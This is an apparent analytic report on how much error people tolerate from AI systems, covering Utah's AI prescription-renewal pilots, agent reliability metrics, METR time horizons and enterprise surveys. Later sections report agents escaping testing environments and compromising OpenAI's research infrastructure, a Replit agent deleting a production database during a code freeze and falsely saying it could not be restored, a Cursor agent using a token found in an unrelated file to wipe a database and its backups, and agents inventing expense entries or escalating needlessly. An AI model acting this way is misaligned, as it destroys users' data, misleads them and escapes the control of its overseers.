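Suppose every request has a correct answer, doctors find it 93% of the time, the AI finds it 97% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They would agree in about 90% of cases, even though the AI is more accurate. A perfect AI would agree with the doctors only 93% of the time, while an AI that copied all their habits, including their mistakes, would always agree. A 90% agreement rate could also come from perfect doctors and an AI that is wrong one time in ten. Requiring a high rate of agreement may therefore favour an AI that imitates doctors over one that is more accurate.

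The IDx-DR trial avoided this problem by using a reference that was better than an ordinary eye exam. More careful readers graded the same disease from better images, so researchers could discover that ophthalmologists miss cases and that the AI misses fewer. Prescription renewals have no equivalent reference. The nearest substitute would be to follow patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed for months and compare their side effects, hospital visits and missed doses with those of similar patients who renewed through a doctor. Utah's AI office has scheduled most of its outcome measures for later phases.

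Agreement rates also don't reflect severity. Doctronic's list includes both vitamin D and the blood thinner apixaban, and a disagreement about either counts the same. A company could raise its rate by attracting more vitamin D renewals, much as a self-driving company could improve its disengagement figure by driving more highway miles.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the pilot immediately. In its letter, the Board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill requires a licensed practitioner to reassess the patient, checking for side effects, drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. Without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

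The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that 11 of the Board's 14 members had signed the letter, described the Board's role as advisory, and argued that the pilot was already safe because a doctor reviewed every renewal in phase 1. It added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and invited the Board to help evaluate the data and future proposals.

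This reply addressed the remaining risk in phase 1, when a doctor could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy, but it was a weaker answer to worries about the later phases. In phase 2, a doctor may spot a mistake only after the patient has collected the pills. The American College of Physicians objected to any system that approves renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time, and Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, warned that human review would become intermittent instead of continuous.

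The Board objected to renewing prescriptions without a reassessment, not to the error rate. It cited no rate and didn't ask for a lower one, and the state had yet to publish the agreement figures. The AI does ask patients about side effects, interactions and whether the drug is working, so the disagreement was over whether those questions count as a reassessment when no clinician asks them. If only a licensed practitioner can reassess a patient, even 100% agreement with doctors wouldn't be enough. But the Board also supported exploring AI in medicine and asked for a suspension "pending further discussion", which suggests that its most immediate grievance was that others had decided without it.

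Two weeks later, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy pointed out in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill from their own records without a doctor's authorization. The office argued that requiring Doctronic to obtain a patient's full medical record would hold it to a standard that several conventional ways of getting a refill don't meet.

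The dispute resembles the one over which human driver to compare with a self-driving car. The Board described a careful, competent doctor who reassesses the patient at every refill, while the state described someone closer to the average doctor. Both descriptions could be accurate. The state's baseline is probably the better guide to what would happen to patients without the AI, some of whom would get no renewal at all. The office cites an estimate that not taking medication as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 US deaths a year, though nobody has shown how many of those a faster renewal service could prevent. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, also argues that patients do have trouble getting renewals and that the pilot should be analyzed rather than dismissed.

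The Board's standard also has merit, and the office conceded part of the point by acknowledging that missing records matter most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers. An emergency doctor without the patient's records can at least examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember them. The office recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or have a free telehealth appointment. It also proposed removing the heart-rhythm drug flecainide from the list, requiring extra questions and regular doctor's visits for people on blood thinners, and deleting the company's disclaimer of malpractice liability. Most of these changes reduced the harm an error could do, and none set a new error rate.

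### After the October 2026 expansion

Utah has since expanded the program, adding three pilots in October 2026 that could eventually provide medication or care plans without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). August AI will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor therapy. Nolla Health's system goes further than Doctronic's by issuing first prescriptions, but only for topical treatments of non-severe acne. The state's two best-known health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

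The state's tolerance is now more explicit. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agent ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with doctors before it moves to lighter review. Nolla needs at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops", the rules that make it block or escalate a case, for example when the patient is pregnant. This is a simple version of aviation's severity scale, since it allows some disagreement with doctors about acne treatment but no prescribing to patients the rules exclude. A severe adverse event also pauses autonomous prescribing and puts doctors back in charge of every case.

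Nolla's 95% limit is lower than Legion's 98% and 99%, even though starting a treatment usually takes more judgment than renewing one. The difference is defensible because a poor choice of acne cream does less harm than a mistake with an antidepressant, and doctors may reasonably prefer different creams. Nolla says that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, which leaves little margin. If the office applied the limit only to the 100 patients in the first stage, Nolla would have about a 21% chance of failing with a true rate of 96%. A system with a true rate of 92% would have an 18% chance of passing. The office refers to sustained agreement over hundreds of cases, which would make it less likely to fail a system that meets the limit or pass one that doesn't.

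The published descriptions of Nolla's later stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews of every prescription in the second stage and weekly reviews of a sample in the third. The office describes weekly reviews followed by monthly audits of at least 10% of cases. A daily review could catch a new kind of AI mistake within a day, while a monthly audit might leave it undetected for weeks.

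Doctronic's rules have changed as well. The system previously left phase 1 after 250 renewals in total. Each group of medications now needs 250 of its own and the office's approval, so a good record with allergy pills can't substitute for evidence about blood thinners. The company has also dropped flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug, from its list. The original agreement ran for 12 months, and extending it beyond October 2026 required a new decision by the office.

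The Board now has an AI working group that meets regularly with the AI office and comments on proposals before approval. The office also plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals. The Board still has no veto, because the agreements need the signatures of the AI office and the relevant regulator, usually the Division of Professional Licensing. The state has also not accepted the Board's view that a licensed practitioner must authorize every refill. Once a group of medications reaches phase 2, Doctronic's AI can send those renewals straight to the pharmacy.

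## Average success and repeatable success in AI agents

Developers usually score a software agent by the average share of test tasks it completes. That average is a poor guide to whether a company can let the agent work unsupervised, because two agents that both complete 90% of tasks can fail in different ways. One might always complete the same 90 of 100 tasks and always fail the other ten. The other might have a 90% chance of completing each task, so nobody can predict which attempts will fail. A company could give people the ten tasks the first agent fails and let it do the rest unsupervised. With the second, the company would have to check everything or accept the errors.

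### Errors over many steps

Long tasks give an agent many chances to fail. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If errors at different steps are independent, the agent finishes correctly with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%. To finish 99% of such tasks, it would have to get each step right about 99.98% of the time.

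Errors often aren't independent. An agent that misreads a request at the start may get every later step wrong too. This makes the average error rate per step a worse predictor of how many tasks will fail. In an extreme case, an agent with the same 1% error rate per step could get every step wrong in 1% of tasks and make no errors in the other 99%.

The calculation also assumes that the agent never repairs a mistake. If it fixes half of its errors before they do any damage, its success rate rises from 61% to 78%. If it fixes 90% of them, the rate rises to 95%. But some steps, such as paying a fraudster, are irreversible.

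Current agents are still weak at recovering from tool problems, such as a rejected request or an unsuccessful lookup. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 simulated office tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, and checked whether the final records were correct. Averaged across 14 models, about 80% of failures were mainly failures to recover from a tool problem. Sometimes the agent carried on as if the action had worked. The share was 96% for Claude Opus 5 and 97% for GPT-6 Astra, though the category is broad and doesn't identify the underlying cause.

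### Repeating the same task

Researchers measure repeatable success with pass^*k*, the share of tasks that an agent completes in all *k* attempts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) takes this measure from a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues. If an agent has a 90% chance of completing each task and its attempts are independent, its pass^8 is 0.9^8, or about 43%. An agent that always completes the same 90 of 100 tasks has a pass^8 of 90%. Raising the average success rate to the power *k* gives the correct pass^*k* only if every task is equally hard for the agent.

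The difference matters to a company whose customers keep making the same request. It matters less if every job is different, because both agents have the same chance, about 43%, of completing all eight tasks in a random draw.

Li and colleagues ran each model 20 times on each task.

| Model | Average success | Tasks completed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 22.0% |
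| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5's failures are heavily concentrated in particular tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, it would have completed only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row. A buyer who went by average success rate would prefer GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, although Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than twice as many tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of the tasks at least once, but on 78% of all tasks it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others.

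Other tests have found similar gaps. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), only 12 of the 24 tasks that succeeded at least once in five runs succeeded every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents scored two to three times lower when they had to succeed in all three attempts instead of at least one.

Even 20 successes in 20 attempts at a single task show with 95% confidence only that the agent fails at it less than about 14% of the time.

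### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to separate reliability from average success. The researchers, all at Princeton, surveyed how industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess reliability, and derived four dimensions of reliability and twelve metrics to measure them.

| Dimension | What the metrics cover |
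|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts have the same outcome, use the same types of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when tools fail, data formats or tool interfaces change, or someone rephrases the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails, and a score that combines the two |
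| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how severe the violations are |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 general tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also paraphrased the instructions, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of the data. After an agent finished a task, they asked it how confident it was, and they used a language model to judge whether it had broken any rules.

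Over those 24 months, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Recent models broke fewer rules and were better at estimating their overall chances of success, but they remained inconsistent from one attempt to the next. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the request.

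These results come from one agent design per benchmark, so a better design might change them. The conference version of the paper covers models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It also corrects a mistake that readers found in the formula for outcome consistency.

### Scoring consistency and safety

Let *p* be the share of attempts at a task that succeed. Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

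(2*p* − 1)^2.

A task that succeeds in four attempts out of five scores (1.6 − 1)^2 = 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. An agent that completes every task four times out of five therefore has an outcome consistency of 0.36, while one that always completes the same 80% of tasks and fails the rest has an outcome consistency of 1, although both have an average success rate of 80%. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy. Using five attempts also inflates the score slightly, since an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

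Applying the same formula to the standard errors that Li and colleagues report for two newer models implies an outcome consistency of about 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference fits the gap in their 20-run results.

The safety score is

1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity of a violation),

where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Suppose one agent commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks, such as putting a file in the wrong folder. Its score is 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99. Another agent commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks, such as deleting a customer database. Its score is 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. Few companies would consider these agents equally safe.

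Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare, severe failures. For example, an agent that scores 0.8 for consistency, 0.9 for robustness and 0.7 for predictability has an overall score of 0.8. Including the database-deleting agent's safety score of 0.99 would raise the average to about 0.85. They instead treat safety as a constraint that an agent has to meet whatever its other scores.

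This solves only part of the problem, because the safety score is an average. Its severity weights also differ by at most a factor of four, whereas aviation's limits fall by a factor of 100 with each step up in severity. A company would do better to set a separate limit for each level of severity, but it would need far more testing than 26 tasks provide. Even if none of 130 independent attempts led to a severe violation, the company could conclude from the 3/*p* rule only that such violations happen in fewer than about one attempt in 43.

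### Does reliability follow from accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with equal accuracy can still differ in reliability. They accept that a perfect agent would be reliable, but argue that current agents are far from perfect.

Each side is partly right about outcome consistency, depending on the agent's average success. Under the formula, an agent with 80% average success can have an outcome consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1. At 99%, the lowest possible value is about 0.96, so measuring consistency separately adds little. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives the objection some support. It applied the same framework to CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and found that the most accurate agent was also the most consistent.

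An accurate agent can still be unpredictable if it is bad at judging its own work. In the same CORE-Bench study, 93% of runs succeeded, but the agents' average stated confidence was 32.1%. A company that sent low-confidence work to people for review would probably have had them checking a lot of correct work.

Confidence scores that help predict an agent's errors can save a company money. Suppose an agent gets 10% of invoices wrong, each error costs $50, and reviewers cost $1 per invoice and catch 90% of errors. Reviewing every invoice would cost $1.50 per invoice on average, including the errors that reviewers miss. If all the errors were in the 10% of invoices the agent was least confident about, reviewing only those would reduce the average to $0.60. If the agent's confidence were unrelated to its errors, the same policy would cost $4.65 per invoice.

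Rabanser and colleagues also argue that requirements should rise with autonomy, and that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but "an unacceptable autonomous system". This is too sweeping. If each error cost $5, review would break even at an error rate of about 22%, so the company should let an agent that fails on 10% of tasks run without review. The claim is much stronger where errors are expensive or irreversible.

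Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool, which would be useless if it produced the same ideas every time. They suggest that users leave out any metric that conflicts with their purpose.

### Recovery, control and escalation

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adopts the four dimensions and adds two for agents that act on the outside world or keep a memory. *Recoverability* is how well and how quickly an organization can detect, stop, reverse or contain a failure. *Governability* is how well it can audit and constrain the agent's decisions over time.

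Recovery time can matter as much as the error rate. An agent that pays 10,000 invoices evenly over 24 hours might send every payment to the wrong account because of a corrupted supplier file. A company that notices after an hour would have about 417 bad payments to recover, while one that notices after a day would have 10,000.

Pan and colleagues call average task success the "least informative form" of evidence, because it doesn't show how the agent worked, how often people used it, whether failures were connected or how severe they were. They also count it as a success when an agent recognizes that its reasoning is incomplete and escalates the case to a person. An agent that completes 80 tasks correctly, escalates 15 for good reason and gets five wrong would usually score 80%, but by this standard it behaved reliably 95% of the time. Only justified escalations can count, because otherwise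 an agent that escalated everything would score 100%. Doctors considered 31% of the escalations by Doctronic's prescription agent overly cautious, so a company would also need to track unnecessary escalations.

A company might have a second agent check the first one's work. As with the two safety systems at Sizewell B, multiplying the agents' error rates gives the chance that both fail only if their failures are independent. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

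Pan and colleagues use California's disengagement reports from December 2017 to November 2019 to illustrate a related problem. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly over that period, but its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if disengagements were independent. Once the researchers allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero. The improvements at Cruise and Pony.ai remained after the same correction. A company that watches an agent's monthly error count could likewise mistake a month with few errors for progress.

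### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by its length, which is the time a human expert takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent can work alone. To estimate it, METR runs the agent six times on each of a large set of software tasks, fits a curve relating success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 80%.

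The choice of success rate makes a large difference. According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%. METR's curve assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises, so these two horizons determine the rest. If *h*₅₀ and *h*₈₀ are the two horizons, the horizon for a success rate *q* is

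*h*₅₀ × (*h*₈₀ / *h*₅₀)^(ln(*q* / (1 − *q*)) / ln 4).

| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | about 9 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | about 30 seconds (extrapolated) |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also doubtful. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. A small change in an agent's measured ability could therefore greatly change a horizon in that range.

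A 50% horizon is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a company can easily recognize correct work, for example by running automatic tests on new code, it can retry until the agent succeeds and might complete up to two-thirds of these tasks. Otherwise, it can rely on the agent only for the third that it always completes, and only if the company can identify those tasks.

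Horizons have since grown a lot. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in November it published an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

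If that week is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and Astra's 80% horizon is the same fraction of it as GPT-5's was, Astra's 80% horizon is about seven hours. METR has found very similar trends at the two success rates, so this is a reasonable guess. Those trends also mean that agents have become more dependable on tasks of any given length. This is compatible with the findings of Rabanser and colleagues, who tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

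The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that alternative assumptions about how long people take to complete tasks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could change a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The figures apply mainly to software tasks with clear criteria for success. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

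The doubling time gives a rough estimate of how long a company would have to wait for a more reliable agent. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a model that completes software tasks of a certain length half the time would be followed about nine months later by one that completes them 80% of the time. The same calculation gives a wait of almost two and a half years for 99% success, though that figure depends on the extrapolated part of the curve.

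## What companies tolerate from AI agents in practice

Benchmarks of how often agents fail don't show how much failure companies tolerate. Few companies publish an error limit for their agents, so outsiders mostly have to infer one from surveys and the companies' conduct.

### Limits that companies state

In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, an AI coding platform, deleted a customer's production database, which holds the live data that a working product depends on. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible", according to Fortune (2025). Masad was setting a tolerance of zero for one severe failure, without limiting ordinary errors such as code that doesn't run.

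No number of clean tests can prove a failure rate of zero, because the tests required under the 3/*p* rule increase without bound as *p* approaches zero. A company can meet a limit of zero only by making the failure impossible, for example by giving the agent no access to live data.

Vague statements about acceptable errors are easier to find than precise limits. The consultancy BCG advises companies to deploy agents in line with their "risk appetite" and leaves them to work out the number. Contracts can also contain precise figures for things other than errors, such as availability. A promise that an agent will be available 99.9% of the time allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, but it doesn't limit how many invoices the agent gets wrong. Legion Health's prescription agent does have a limit on errors, in the form of minimum rates of agreement with doctors, but a state office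 set those rates, not a customer or the company.

### Why the surveys seem to conflict

Surveys cover many more companies, but their results look contradictory. Lichtenberg (2025) reports that only 6% of companies fully trust agents to run their core processes. In a survey by Caylent, a cloud services firm, 98% of business leaders said they would let agents change production systems autonomously under specific conditions (Redmond Channel Partner, *Enterprise AI Agents Move Into Production, Putting Guardrails in the Spotlight*). The results of two other surveys fall in between. BCG conducted one with *MIT Sloan Management Review*, and the technology news site VentureBeat conducted the other, which Plumb (2026) describes in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*.

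| Survey | Respondents | What they said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, July 2025 | 603 leaders worldwide | They fully trust agents to run core processes alone | 6% |
| Caylent, August 2026 | 200 leaders in the US and Canada | They would prefer agents to resolve incidents alone, with people reviewing afterwards | 8.5% |
| BCG and *MIT Sloan Management Review* | Companies | They let agents make decisions | 10% |
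| VentureBeat, August 2026 | About 118 organizations with autonomous agents | They let low-risk agents make some changes without human review | 32% |
| VentureBeat, August 2026 | The same | They do so or are building systems to do so within a year | 56% |
| Caylent, August 2026 | 200 leaders in the US and Canada | They would allow autonomous production changes under specific conditions | 98% |

Most of the conflict between these figures comes from their wording. A company could let an agent correct its help pages without review but have a person approve every change to its payroll system. It might also be willing to drop that approval if it could reverse any payroll change within a day. This company would count toward VentureBeat's 32% and Caylent's 98% but not toward the 6%.

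The 98% figure is the least informative of these because everyone in Caylent's sample was already exploring agents, and it excludes only those who said no safeguard would ever be enough. Caylent's other question is more informative because it asked respondents to choose how much freedom an agent should have when something breaks. 30.5% wanted the agent to raise an alert and leave the decision to a person, while 8.5% wanted it to handle everything.

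### Did companies become more cautious?

In VentureBeat's figures, the share of organizations that already let some changes through on automated tests alone or were building toward it fell from 75% in July to 56% a month later. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

According to Renascence, VentureBeat surveyed 108 enterprises in July. It surveyed 140 in August, about 118 of which had autonomous agents. Even if all 108 July respondents had agents, the 95% confidence interval for the drop would run from about 7 to 31 percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. A change in who answered is more plausible, since each survey drew a separate, self-selected group of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The share of respondents with the final say over AI purchases rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. But the figure fell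 among these decision-makers too, from 88% to 61%.

Between June and August, companies' plans to allow releases without human review appear to have changed more than their practice. *The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) reports that in June, 34% already allowed some releases without human review and 33% were building toward it. The June survey covered 157 enterprises with at least 100 employees, according to Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap*. Among all 140 August respondents, including those without agents, the figures were 27% and 20%. If the June percentages also cover every respondent, the share building toward such releases fell by 13 points, while the share already allowing them fell by seven, a drop that could easily be chance.

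### Agents that passed their tests and failed a customer

In the past year, half of the enterprises in the June survey had released an agent or other language-model feature that passed internal tests and then failed a customer. A quarter had done so more than once. In August, 61% of the organizations that test before release reported at least one such failure.

These are shares of companies, not error rates, and they depend heavily on how much each company uses its agents. Suppose one company's agent fails badly in one conversation in 100,000 and handles 100,000 conversations a year. The chance of at least one bad failure in the year is about 63%. If another company's agent has 50 times the failure rate, one conversation in 2,000, but handles only 1,000 conversations a year, the chance is about 39%, so that company is less likely to report a failure.

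Only 5% of the June respondents fully trusted automated evaluation, although 66% relied on it alone for some releases or planned to. Under the break-even rule, a company doesn't need to trust a test fully to use it where errors do little harm, but the gap between trust and reliance may still be dangerous, as VentureBeat suggests. It is more worrying for agents that deal with customers. The survey's "low-risk" category also depends on each company's own definition.

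### Withdrawing an agent

Companies withdraw an agent when its failures, or even a single failure, exceed what they will tolerate. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries by Sinch, a communications platform. It found that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after launch. The most common trigger was exposure of customer data, followed by invented answers or damage to the brand. In 16% of cases the company couldn't diagnose what had gone wrong.

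Since 62% of enterprises had agents in production, at least 36% must have both withdrawn an agent and had one running, assuming that the withdrawal and production figures cover the same respondents. These companies seem willing to keep using agents but not to tolerate particular failures.

Among companies with the most mature governance, the withdrawal rate was 81%. Sinch's chief product officer, Daniel Morris, argues that these companies see failures sooner because they monitor their agents better. That is plausible, and it would mean that some other companies have errors they haven't noticed. But companies with mature governance may also run more agents, and so have more to withdraw, or may have improved their governance because an agent failed.

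In a Deloitte survey of 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, only 21% reported having a mature governance model for agents, while 74% expected to use agents at least moderately by 2027. Deloitte's idea of maturity includes clear boundaries between the decisions an agent can make alone and those that need human approval. If a company has no such boundaries, its tolerance for errors can be inferred from what it lets agents do, but the company has hardly stated it. Use may well grow faster than governance, since BCG expects the share of companies that let agents make decisions to rise from 10% to 35% within three years.

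Most of these sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they describe. Sinch found that satisfaction with communications infrastructure, which it sells, predicted success better than governance or spending did. Caylent sells services for running AI on Amazon's cloud. Amazon's cloud division and Workato, which sells automation software, co-sponsored the survey behind the 6% figure. Deloitte and BCG sell advice on governance. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, reports that people verify 69% of agents' decisions and that monitoring makes this oversight effective.

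The sponsors' interests are a good reason to distrust their explanations and choice of questions, but a weaker reason to distrust the counts. Results that don't help the sponsor deserve more weight, such as Caylent's 8.5%, which does little to promote autonomous cloud operations.

### Failing half the time at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers use agents that fail at much of what they attempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the company's estimate that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The median researcher still used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that each researcher's agents ran for an average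 of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents.

This makes sense if checking is quick. Suppose a task would take a researcher *H* hours, the agent completes it with probability *s*, and checking the result takes *k* hours. If the researcher always recognizes a failure, and a failure does no harm, delegating saves an average of *sH* hours of work and costs *k* hours of checking. Ignoring the price of the agent, it pays when

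*s* > *k* / *H*.

If checking an agent's work on a three-hour task takes 20 minutes, the agent needs to succeed only about 11% of the time to break even. At a 46% success rate, it saves about 83 minutes of work on average for each 20-minute check. On a six-hour task with a 35% success rate, it saves about 126 minutes, so the agent may be more useful on the longer tasks even though it fails at them more often.

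The calculation is also too pessimistic because it counts a task as worthless if the agent can't finish it alone. OpenAI's earlier report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. A researcher who spends ten minutes redirecting an agent may still save most of a day.

Success rates vary widely by type of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Delegating more monitoring would therefore raise the overall success rate even if the agents didn't improve. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23% in March to 46% in October may partly reflect a different mix of tasks.

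### When checking is expensive or careless

Some failures are hard to spot. BCG describes an expense agent that couldn't read some receipts and invented plausible entries, including fake restaurant names. A clerk could catch these only by comparing each entry with its receipt, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save.

Research can be even harder to check. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* explains that success in open-ended research often isn't immediately clear, unlike in the narrow tasks where agents have made the most progress. For example, OpenAI released a large set of mathematics results on October 6, 2026. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

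Reviewers may pay less attention when the work comes from an AI. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) cites a Wharton study in which people tended to accept AI output with little scrutiny, even when it was wrong. In another study, managers were less likely to review a document carefully if they believed an "AI employee" had produced it.

If the researcher in the three-hour example catches 90% of failures instead of all of them, 5.4% of tasks end in an unnoticed error, because the agent fails 54% of the time. Delegation saves about 63 minutes per task after checking, so it is worthwhile as long as an unnoticed error wastes less than about 19 hours of work. A faulty chart in an internal memo probably wastes less than that, but a bug that spoils a month-long training run wastes far more.

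OpenAI accepted agents that failed at most of their longer tasks, but it has been much less tolerant of security failures. On July 20, 2026, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, a breach that threatened its control of them. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. California considers even that response inadequate. EconoTimes reports that the state sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments.

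### Work that a client accepts or rejects whole

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's work would satisfy a client who pays for a finished product. OpenAI's researchers can rescue half-finished work, but such a client may not want to. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using real freelance projects in fields such as software, design and architecture. The Decoder reports that there are 240 projects, worth $144,000 in total. Scale AI, which helped create the index, says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

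Human evaluators compare the agent's finished work with a professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good, with no credit for nearly right work. The best agent scored 2.5% at the benchmark's launch in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

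Small flaws add up across the parts of a project, much as they do over the steps of a long task. If each project had ten parts, the agent's errors were independent, and any bad part caused a rejection, a score of 2.5% would mean getting each part right about 69% of the time, and a score of 41.3% would mean about 92%.

The right comparison for Fable 5.2's score is about 50%, not 100%, because a second professional exactly as good as the first would average 50% if evaluators never called a tie. Fable 5.2 isn't far below that, although its failures could be much worse than a professional's.

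Whether a client should tolerate a 59% rejection rate depends on the cost of checking. A client could try the agent first and hire a freelancer for $200 only if the agent's work wasn't good enough. At a 41.3% acceptance rate, this saves money if running the agent and judging its work together cost less than about $83. At a 2.5% acceptance rate, the limit would have been $5. But an agency that sent the agent's work to its clients without checking it would disappoint most of them.

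### The deleted databases

A client can prevent harm by rejecting a bad design, but not by rejecting a deletion that has already happened. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a customer's production database during a code freeze, a period when the software should stay unchanged. It then told him he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it manually.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, had a similar accident on April 24, 2026. A Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to Aquino, the agent ran into a problem with login credentials and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a token to authorize the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. The token gave it full access to PocketOS's account with its hosting provider, Railway, whose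 API did not require confirmation. The agent deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds.

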